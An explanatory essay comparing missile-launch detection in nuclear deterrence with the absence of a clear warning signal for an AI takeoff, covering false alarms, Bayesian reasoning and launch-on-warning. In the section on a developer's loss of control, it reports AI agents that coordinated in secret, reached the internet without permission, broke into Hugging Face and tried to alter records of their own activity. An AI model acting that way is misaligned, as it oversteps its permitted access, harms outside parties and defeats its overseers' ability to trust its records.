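# Detection signals in nuclear deterrence and in AI takeoff

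## What is being compared, and what makes a warning signal clear?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a state from a nuclear attack by making it expect that the attack would fail or do it more harm than good. For more than sixty years, deterrence has relied on machines that detect an attack in its first minutes. An intercontinental ballistic missile's engines burn for some three to five minutes, producing a bright exhaust plume whose heat is detected by infrared sensors on satellites. For two North Korean missiles, the figures in the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) imply a first detection about 45 seconds after liftoff for the liquid-fueled one and about 30 seconds for the solid-fueled one. A warhead bound for Boston would then have most of its 40-minute flight left.

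Researchers, and more recently governments, have begun to worry about another sudden danger, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and their abilities rise faster than anyone can follow. That process produces nothing like a missile's plume. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, describes a scenario in which research speeds up enormously in secret inside AI companies, and the outside world notices little until the resulting systems start to act in it. The developers may not know much more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it may be unable to build the tools that would show whether its systems are becoming safer or slipping out of control as they design their successors.

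### Deterrence, first strikes and second strikes

Strategists first defined two forms of deterrence side by side in 1960, according to the Royal Australian Navy's annotated bibliography *Deterrence by Denial* (2025). Deterrence by denial convinces an opponent that an act will not achieve its purpose. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gain. This often means threatening to destroy much of the opponent's population and industry, according to the political scientist John Mearsheimer, quoted by the Atlantic Council. A missile shield that worked would deter by denial. The American Physical Society's study group found that no shield yet developed has proved effective against a realistic intercontinental attack, so deterrence among the large nuclear powers relies almost entirely on the threat of punishment.

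A country can punish an attacker only if its weapons survive long enough to be used. A first strike here means an attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) recounts that during the Cold War, both Washington and Moscow feared a first strike with thousands of weapons. Second-strike capability means having nuclear forces that can still retaliate after such an attack. Under mutual assured destruction, or MAD, each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither gains by starting.

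A state can protect its ability to retaliate by hiding its weapons, chiefly in submarines, or by firing them before the incoming warheads land. Strategists call early firing launch on warning, and it requires a detection signal. The belief that deterrence depends on seeing the launch goes back at least to Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser. In a mid-1959 passage that the National Security Archive quotes, he argued that once American sensors could detect the launch phase of a Soviet attack, the United States would have time to ready its missiles and fire them before Soviet warheads destroyed them. The radars that followed gave commanders about fifteen minutes. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a later arrangement in which satellites and coastal radars supplied the warning, the North American air defence command passed it to the president, and only the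 president could order a launch.

### Takeoff, self-improvement and superintelligence

The AI side of the comparison also has a founding argument, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines. It could then design better machines than people can, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, states what Good left implicit, that this step can repeat. One system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building systems than the last.

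Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain how this loop might speed up. A more capable or cheaper system can do more research, so each improvement in effect enlarges the research workforce and brings the next improvement sooner. They estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

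If the loop produced years' worth of progress in months or less, the result would be an intelligence explosion, a term Chan and colleagues take from Good. AI takeoff is a broader term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, however long that takes. The end point is superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

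People disagree about whether a takeoff would be fast, or would happen at all. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet, who expect diminishing returns or more basic limits to cut the loop short. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but that gains from the newest systems are probably getting close.

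### Five properties of a clear signal

A detection signal is an observation used to tell whether a dangerous act is happening. It can fail by appearing when the act is not happening (a false alarm) or by not appearing when it is (a miss). A missile launch is the usual standard for a clear signal because, at its best, it has five properties that warnings of other dangers often lack.

1. It marks a discrete event. A missile has left its silo or it has not, and the departure has a time and a place. AI research offers no obvious equivalent. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and on that usage the process has already begun. Anthropic keeps the term for a system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened yet. A government that wanted to react to the start of recursive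 self-improvement would first have to choose between these definitions.

2. It is reliable, with few false alarms and few misses. The two errors do different damage. A false alarm of a missile attack could start the war that the warning system exists to prevent, while a miss could leave a state with silo-based missiles and nothing left to fire.

3. It leaves time to respond. The response window is the time between detecting a dangerous act and the moment when a response no longer helps. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and by the estimate that the Union of Concerned Scientists cites, detection, assessment and briefing leave an American president at most 12 of them for the decision. Nobody can put a figure on the window for an AI takeoff, since its length depends on how fast the loop runs. Chan and colleagues warn that it may close once an intelligence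 explosion begins, and they want governments to prepare their responses beforehand.

4. It shows who acted. Sensors that track a missile from its launch site also show whose territory it came from, although a launch from a submerged submarine gives away less. Software leaves a fainter trail. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks made with the help of AI to be harder to trace to a particular attacker, and they think this could tempt some states to try them.

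5. Everyone concerned knows that it has been seen. Philosophers speak of common knowledge when everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The idea is at the centre of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), an essay about AI with general abilities like a person's. A fire alarm, Yudkowsky argued, is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, yet people leave the building for the alarm, because each of them knows that the others have heard it too. Grace (2021) restates his claim about AI as a prediction: no future development will prove the danger so clearly that alarm becomes acceptable to everyone at once. Deterrence needs common knowledge as well, since an attacker who believes that the victim has noticed nothing has little reason to fear an answer.

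Reliability has an exact measure, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds an observer gives the danger before an observation, and the posterior odds are those the observer should give it afterwards. Suppose a sensor catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of nights without an attack. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. If the prior odds of an attack tonight are 1 to 10,000, an alarm raises them to about 1 to 10, so an attack is still improbable. If a crisis has already raised the odds to 1 to 10, the same alarm raises them to 99 to 1. What a signal justifies therefore depends on the circumstances in which it arrives,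 even when the instrument is very good.

With the same sensor, a night without an alarm is also evidence. It divides the odds of an attack by about a hundred, because an attack would almost certainly have set off the alarm. An observation that is about equally probable whether or not a hypothesis is true has a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely changes the odds. Much of the evidence about AI takeoff may be like this. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain awkward findings without giving up their view. When a model handled a mouse and keyboard badly, those expecting a plateau could see a deep limit on its intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress could see a fault in the surrounding software that would soon be fixed.

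### A rival's dominance and a developer's loss of control

A missile warning is mainly meant to reveal an attack by another state. A warning about AI might have to reveal either of two dangers, which Hendrycks and colleagues discuss together. A state might build a highly capable AI, keep control of it and use it to dominate its rivals, or it might accidentally lose control of the AI and endanger every state, including itself.

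Dominance is the closer parallel to the nuclear case because an actor chooses to seek it and can in principle be deterred. Rivals need to detect the leader pulling ahead while they can still do something about it. This could happen quickly, since Ord notes that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a competitor only a few months behind. Chan and colleagues add that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that this prospect could push rivals into pre-emptive action.

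Because nobody chooses to lose control of an AI, a threat of punishment adds little to the harm that a government would already suffer from an AI it could not stop, though it can make the government more careful about the risks it runs. The warning also has to reach different people, starting with the developers, and the AI may interfere with it, whereas a missile does nothing to hide its plume from the crew that fired it. Chan and colleagues recount an incident at the AI company OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, assigned to cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

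The two dangers could look alike from outside. A rival that learns only that a foreign laboratory has sped up sharply cannot tell whether the staff there are still in charge. This uncertainty matters little to the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues, who hold that both outcomes threaten the rival's survival and would justify a threat to sabotage the project, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But it matters a good deal to anyone designing a warning, because evidence that a laboratory is far ahead does not show whether it can control what it has built.

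### The thesis and two doubts

Together, these pieces suggest a simple argument. Nuclear deterrence works because an attack gives a clear signal in time for the target to respond, but an AI takeoff would give no such signal. Threats to respond to a takeoff will therefore fail to deter it, and governments that wait for an alarm will act too late.

The premise about nuclear weapons may be wrong, or at least too strong. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that submarines at sea are not vulnerable to attack, so nobody is under pressure to launch their missiles on warning. It quotes an interview in which Admiral Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, said "we can always counterattack, no matter what they do". If he was right, MAD could survive a complete failure of the satellites. AI would still differ, because a state that misses a missile launch has its submarines, while a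 state that misses a rival's takeoff may have nothing comparable in reserve. Even the submarines might not be enough, because Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might reveal where they are. Early warning could then matter more for AI than it has for nuclear weapons.

The premise about AI may also be too strong, because much of AI development is visible. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a large state project to build superintelligence, in a desert compound full of chips, would be "easily observed by satellite". Companies also publish measurements of their own acceleration. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. It also reports, in figures cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI completed 1% of its research and development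 work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

Numbers like these are useful evidence, but disclosing them is voluntary, and they show a continuous trend with no clear threshold. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the chips inside are computing, and Anthropic judges that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

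## How is a missile launch detected, and how far can the alarm be trusted?

Silos are hard to conceal, and a missile leaving one is harder still. Detecting its plume is only the first step, however. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe what would happen after that. The two US senators were investigating a pair of false alarms, and they explained the whole system along the way. Much of the equipment has changed since then, but the basic design appears to have lasted. The same elements recur in a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, which Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines in detail. (NUDET is military shorthand for a nuclear detonation.)

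### From ignition to impact

The satellite data go straight to several command posts, where the system compares the plume with those of earlier launches. If an attacker fired from submarines and silos at the same time, a coastal radar would detect the submarine missiles within minutes. The large radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, in Alaska, Greenland and England, would detect the intercontinental missiles several minutes later, and a radar in North Dakota would detect them near the end of their flight. Radar beams bounce off the object itself, so radar can keep tracking it after the engines have burned out, and the track shows where each warhead is likely to land.

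Officers judge the evidence as it comes in, and in 1980 they did this through three levels of telephone conference. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at four command posts. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

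The last sensors in the chain are carried on GPS satellites and detect the flash, electromagnetic pulse and radiation of a nuclear explosion, which reveal its location and yield. Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley of the US National Defense University argue in *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018) that only the detonation proves that a missile strike is nuclear, since the missile might be carrying a conventional warhead. That proof would come too late for a government that planned to fire before the warheads landed.

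A missile fired from a submarine near the coast leaves much less time to respond than an intercontinental missile, which takes half an hour to arrive. Before dawn on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military aide to President Carter's national security adviser, about a missile that a submarine had apparently fired off the coast of Oregon. The alarm was false, but Odom wrote afterwards that it had made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

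Even the longer flight, about half an hour, leaves the president little time to decide. A 1975 report by the research institute RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019), found that American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them. Detection, radar confirmation and waking the president take up more of the half-hour. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later a disarmament specialist at Princeton, estimated in The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most ten minutes to decide.

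### Two sensors, two kinds of physics

The American system looks for every missile in two ways, by the heat of its engine and by its radar echo. The military calls this dual phenomenology, and Hart and Goldwater describe it as a fundamental feature of the design. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo, while a dead satellite returns an echo but has no plume. Something that fools one kind of sensor will therefore seldom fool the other at the same moment, whereas the same glint could fool two infrared satellites. Richard Cammarota, a US Air Force officer, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine in the 1980s that commanders normally took no significant action until another source had verified the satellites' report, except when a single source gave early and substantial evidence.

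Requiring two sensors to agree before an alarm sounds reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more attacks. Suppose that each of two independent sensors catches 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm per thousand days. If either sensor can sound the alarm alone, the system misses only one attack in 10,000 but gives about two false alarms every thousand days. If both have to agree, a false alarm comes only once in a million days, or about 2,700 years, but the system misses about 2% of attacks. Nuño and Standley report that insiders call this increase in missed attacks "the silent sensor syndrome". They think the American programme for detecting nuclear explosions puts an unhealthy emphasis on eliminating false alarms.

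Lowering a sensor's threshold lets it detect fainter launches, but it also picks up more aurora, solar glare and interference. Strategic Command's instruction describes this balance as adjustable, but adds that the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes shows that the American military deliberately sets the balance differently for different users. Commanders within range of short-range missiles want the fastest possible warning and accept more false reports to get it, because taking shelter needlessly does them little harm. Warning of a nuclear attack on North America has to meet a much stricter standard, although much of it comes from the same satellites.

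### How the error rates are known

Engineers calibrate a detector by comparing its reports with what actually happened, and missile warning gives them many chances to do so. Hayes notes that the crew at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado sees between 6 and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, and during recent wars in Ukraine and the Middle East the combatants have sometimes fired hundreds in a day. Space launches and American test flights are especially useful because crews know about them in advance and can tell when a sensor misses one it should have detected. Strategic Command's instruction defines two errors for its regional warning crews. A "false report" describes an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release, and a "mission failure" is a valid event that nobody reported. Analysts grade performance on ten measures, which remain secret.

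Hart and Goldwater's figures give a rough idea of the false-alarm rate in their time. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147, about one every four days, on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four led to a threat assessment conference. One of the four followed a real launch in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training. Odom (1980) reported the next day, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that the area one of them might have reached included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other three were errors, including the alarm that woke Odom in October 1979, when a radar had picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Three serious errors in 18 months is about one every six months, so the figure of one per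 thousand days understates the error rate in that period. Hayes found no comparable recent figures in public.

This calibration is limited because test launches involve one missile or a handful, and nobody tries to blind the sensors at the same time. No one has ever observed a mass nuclear attack, so the chance of detecting one has to be extrapolated from much smaller events. Hart and Goldwater also doubted whether controllers who had quickly recognised bad data could have handled a real attack that arrived just after it. Nuño and Standley suggest that an enemy could deliberately provoke false alarms until operators grew reluctant to declare an emergency.

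### What the sensors detect poorly

An early-warning system can readily detect and track large ballistic missiles because they burn brightly, then coast under gravity along a path that a computer can predict from a few radar readings. Richter and Tom (2026) explain in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of Chinese early warning, that cruise missiles and bombers give off weaker infrared signatures than rockets and can change course. Stealth aircraft add to the difficulty. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese analyst who acknowledged that even with satellite photographs, there are too many images for people to search.

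The gap in early warning is decades old. Cammarota quoted NORAD's commander, General Robert Herres, who wanted better warning of bombers and cruise missiles to eliminate a "no-warning bomber option" that might attract a Soviet planner. Forty years later, Hayes doubts that the American system can give early warning of modern cruise missiles, drones and other autonomous craft.

Radar and infrared satellites also can't show what a missile is carrying. Richter and Tom cite an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* which argues that a nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile is virtually impossible to distinguish from a conventional one once it is in the air, and that this might drive a country to consider using nuclear weapons first. So even the best signal of a launch may leave the most important question, whether the missile is nuclear, unanswered until impact.

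### Five false alarms

The first well-known error came in October 1960, soon after the first big radars were built. The new radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A radar measures distance by timing its echoes. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. A computer that matches the echo to a later pulse will calculate far too short a distance.

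The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much more convincing. NORAD was testing its computers with software designed to simulate a Soviet attack realistically, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning displays. Screens at three command centres showed 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) recounts that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the emergency airborne command post, without the president aboard. The satellites and radars were reporting no launches, and NORAD ruled out an attack in eight minutes by the Archive's timing, or three according to Cammarota. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the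 precise failure.

Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, counts three more American malfunctions within months. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described all three to President Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The first, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds. On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The alarm lasted 32 minutes. The false alarm recurred on 6 June, when engineers had reconnected the same equipment to find the fault, and the bombers stood down after 17 minutes.

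A 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, in the equipment that assembled these messages, began replacing zeros with twos at random. Officers had reason to doubt the alarm because the command posts were receiving different totals, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the displays that took their data directly from the satellites and radars were blank. NORAD later removed missile counts from its test messages. Brown was satisfied that people had caught the error, but he worried that repeated false alarms might lead them to ignore a real one.

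Podvig (2025) describes the alarm of September 1983 and the rocket of January 1995 as the two most prominent early-warning events on the Soviet and Russian side. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket plumes. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles landed in the half-hour that real ones would have taken to arrive. Fulford, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Petrov doubted the report because it did not look like the first strike he expected. His reasoning was sound, because a faulty sensor can easily produce five missiles, while a state trying to disarm the Soviet Union would hardly have sent so few. The William J. Perry Project, which campaigns on nuclear dangers, thinks a Soviet launch would have been likely without him.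 That is hard to establish, because other people would still have had to accept the alarm and give the order. Podvig advises judging such accidents in the context of doctrine, operations and command arrangements.

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a Black Brant research rocket to study the northern lights, and a Russian radar crew saw what could have been a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crew. By most accounts, officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the radar track showed, within minutes, that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The radar had worked properly, and the mistake lay in interpreting what it detected. A second sensor would not necessarily have corrected that mistake, because an infrared satellite in the right position would also have detected the rocket's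 plume.

### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule shows why officers were right to doubt most of these alarms. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford paper, applies the rule to American warning sensors because they supply imperfect information. Suppose the sensor from the first section, which catches 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per thousand days, is operating in calm times, when the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million.

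In a million such days there would be one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly catch, and about a thousand false alarms. An officer who hears the alarm therefore has about one chance in a thousand, or 0.1%, of facing a real attack. The formula gives the same result, since an alarm multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of 990:

1/999,999 × 990 ≈ 0.00099

A second alarm, from an independent sensor of the same quality, multiplies the odds by 990 again, to about 0.98 to 1, a probability of just under 50%. The probability after the first alarm becomes the prior for the second, a procedure that *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) sets out for radar. Suppose a crisis has raised the prior to one in a thousand before any alarm sounds.

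| Chance of an attack that day, before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (calm) | 0.1% | 49.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 49.8% | 99.9% |

In a calm period, an officer who hears a single alarm should assume that something has gone wrong with the equipment. Even when two excellent sensors agree, the chance that the attack is real is only about even. In a crisis, one alarm is enough to make the chance about even, because an attack is already more likely. The sensor is no more reliable in a crisis and still gives a false alarm every thousand days, but that false alarm now looks to the president like an even chance of being under attack, with ten minutes or less to decide.

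According to Blair, NORAD's practice was similar. It gave roughly equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the likelihood of an attack, and positive indications from any two of these justified a high-confidence assessment. Intelligence reporting high tension could therefore combine with one false alarm to produce "high confidence" in an attack, when the probability, based on the figures above, was only about 50 percent.

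People under pressure may also depart from the arithmetic. RAND describes a general assumption that leaders in a crisis are more inclined, psychologically or strategically, to launch when they see credible signs of an attack. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reports on a model of accidental war between the United States and Russia in which a launch is more likely at times of high tension, because people are then more likely to read an event as a real attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that if the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with serious political tension or Soviet missile tests, American officials might have launched their bombers or done worse.

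Such calculations are less reliable than they look, for two reasons. The first is that they assume the sensors' false alarms are independent. Suppose that in one false alarm out of a hundred, a shared fault sets off both sensors. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 90, and in calm times two alarms imply an 8% chance of an attack instead of 50%. In November 1979 the same false attack appeared at three command centres, but a single error had produced all three displays, so their agreement added no evidence of an attack. Officers had to go back to the sensors for an independent check.

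The prior probability of an attack is harder to estimate than the reliability of the sensors, because test launches can calibrate the sensors but can't show how likely another state is to attack today. If the true prior in calm times is one in ten million, two independent alarms mean a 9% chance of an attack. If it is one in 100,000, they mean a 91% chance. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* proposes using historical data on the severity of wars to help set the threshold for a decision. But data on past wars are little help in estimating the chance of an attack on a particular day, so the officers and the president have to use their own judgement.

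An attacker can take advantage of that judgement. Nuño and Standley recall that on the morning of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, two American radar operators detected more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away, checked their equipment and reported the sighting. Headquarters told them that the planes were friendly B-17 bombers, which was the more probable explanation in a country at peace, but it was wrong. Nuño and Standley fear that today's crews, who also do not believe a surprise nuclear attack will happen, would look for a harmless cause too. The doubt that prevents an accidental war in calm times would therefore also make a surprise attack hardest to recognise then.

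### China's early-warning counterstrike

China is now building a warning system that requires the same judgements. The US Department of Defense reported in December 2025 that China uses several large radar stations and infrared satellites to detect incoming intercontinental missiles, so that it can strike back before the first warheads explode. American officials call this an early warning counterstrike, and it amounts to launch on warning. Richter and Tom trace this approach to the fact that China's nuclear arsenal was small for most of its history. With so few missiles, China had to make sure some would survive a first strike, and a fast response is one way to do that.

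China has both radars and satellites, so it could apply a two-sensor rule, but Richter and Tom think it probably does not. A 2020 military textbook stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms, and an official in the missile forces recently won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which Chinese writers worried mostly about misses, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms.

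Some of the evidence Richter and Tom cite suggests that China does take the risk of false alarms seriously. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. In 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chinese engineers have also published studies of what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom concede that nobody outside China can be highly confident about its procedures, and much of their case rests on what Chinese authors don't write about a very secret system. Their case gives reason for concern about China's safeguards, but it does not prove that they are missing.

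Their most specific worry is data fusion, in which software, often using machine learning, combines readings from many sensors into a single assessment. Fusion can be faster than assessing each sensor separately and less sensitive to noise in any one of them. It also follows the spirit of Bayes' rule, which combines all the available evidence into one probability. But an officer who sees only the combined assessment cannot tell whether the satellite and radar readings agreed or whether one strong reading outweighed the other. An error in the software also affects how both readings are interpreted.

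Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect the United States, like China, to adopt AI-driven fusion to reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster. Experts interviewed for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also saw a chance to make warnings more trustworthy. However, the study cautions that keeping a human in charge may not be enough if new technology corrupts the information that person relies on. In June 1980, American officers could see that the computer's missile counts were false because the sensors' own displays beside them were blank. If the officers had seen only a fused assessment, they would have had nothing to compare it with.

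## Does mutual assured destruction depend on seeing the launch?

The importance of seeing the launch to mutual assured destruction depends partly on when each side plans to retaliate. Software that misleads an officer about an attack is most dangerous in a country that intends to fire before the warheads land. Satellites and radars matter much less to a country that plans to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards.

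### Two ways to guarantee retaliation

Launch on warning needs a fast and reliable alarm, missiles that can leave within minutes, and a leader who can decide almost at once. The alternative is to ride out the attack, which means letting the warheads land and retaliating with whatever survives. This plan needs weapons that the attacker cannot find or destroy, and a way to learn what has happened and get an order to the crews. It does not need a fast alarm, and even the GPS sensors that detect nuclear explosions would report in plenty of time.

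Britain relies entirely on the second plan, since all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described Britain's last resort in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. If a submarine commander judges that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, the commander opens a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, so the destruction itself serves as the detection signal.

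In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) made the classic case for forces that can survive an attack. He argued that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it", while many of his contemporaries thought that nuclear weapons on both sides were enough to prevent war. He calculated that if an enemy with ten thousand missiles attacked ten bombers, each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving, even if they stood at separate, heavily sheltered bases. He was answering a journalist who had claimed that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter such an enemy.

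He did not expect better alarms to solve the problem, because he foresaw that the Soviet Union would become capable of an "essentially warningless attack". A retaliatory force had to do six things: operate affordably and safely in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. Early warning helps mainly with surviving the attack and receiving the decision. Riding out an attack was also difficult, even with submarines, which survived well but were hard to send orders to because an attacker could jam long-distance radio or destroy the command centres.

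### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Wohlstetter wrote that if each side could destroy the other's forces by firing first, the two would be like gunmen in a Western, and delay would be extraordinarily risky for either. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked why gunmen who would both rather walk away might still shoot.

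The chapter opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Either may then fire first, even though each would fire only in self-defence.

Schelling found no such spiral when he tried to derive it for two calculating players, although it seems that small fears should feed on each other until somebody attacks. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Each player also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that chance is 20% on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both choose to hold back, and their fear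 of each other's fear adds nothing to the original danger. If it is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 50%, with no gradual build-up on either side of it.

The spiral does appear once the players depend on warning systems that make mistakes, even though both behave rationally. A government that grows more afraid of an attack demands less evidence before declaring one, so that its system will miss fewer. This raises the chance that a false alarm will set off its own forces. The added danger gives its rival reason to demand less evidence too, which puts the first government in greater danger.

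How far the spiral goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each side answers every extra percentage point of danger with half a point of its own, an initial rise of one point grows to about 1.3 points and stops. If each answers with nine-tenths of a point, the same initial rise grows to more than five points. If both answer with a full point or more, the spiral has no stable stopping point.

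Schelling therefore concluded that two sides would do best to agree to have no warning systems if they are equally likely to attack deliberately, value peace above victory and must have identical systems. They need some warning only if winning a war by surprise would be worth more to them than peace, because the warning would remove the temptation to attack. A milder agreement to make the systems less sensitive would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can count radars but cannot see how much evidence officers will demand in an emergency.

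### When does striking first pay?

A simpler model, of a single government's choice, shows how warning and survivable forces affect the temptation to strike. Suppose a government believes there is a chance *p* that its rival is about to attack. If it strikes first, the war costs it *A*, because some of the rival's weapons will survive. If it waits and the attack comes, its sensors give warning in time with probability *d*. It then retaliates in time and loses *W*. If the sensors fail, it has to retaliate with whatever is left, and it loses a larger amount, *B*, because it can do less against the forces that the attacker has held back and has less to bargain with. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of *p* × (*dW* + (1 − *d*)*B*), and striking first is cheaper only if

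*p* > *A* / (*dW* + (1 − *d*)*B*)

Suppose *A* is 60 and *W* is 65. *B* is 100 for a government whose weapons are vulnerable and 70 for one with submarines or other survivable forces. The table shows how likely each government must think an attack is before it would gain by striking first.

| Chance that warning works | Vulnerable forces | Survivable forces |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 86% |
| 50% | 73% | 89% |
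| 90% | 88% | 92% |
| 100% | 92% | 92% |

With vulnerable forces, good sensors make a large difference. A government without any would strike once it thought an attack somewhat more likely than not, while one with perfect sensors would have to be nearly certain. With survivable forces, the threshold is already high without a single radar, and perfect warning adds only a few points. Rewriting the denominator shows why:

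*dW* + (1 − *d*)*B* = *W* + (1 − *d*)(*B* − *W*)

The last term is the chance that warning fails multiplied by the extra harm if it does. A government can shrink the term by reducing either factor, and if one reaches zero, the other no longer matters. Warning and survivability are therefore substitutes. The popular claim that MAD depends on radar is largely right for a country whose weapons are all in known places, but largely wrong for one with submarines at sea.

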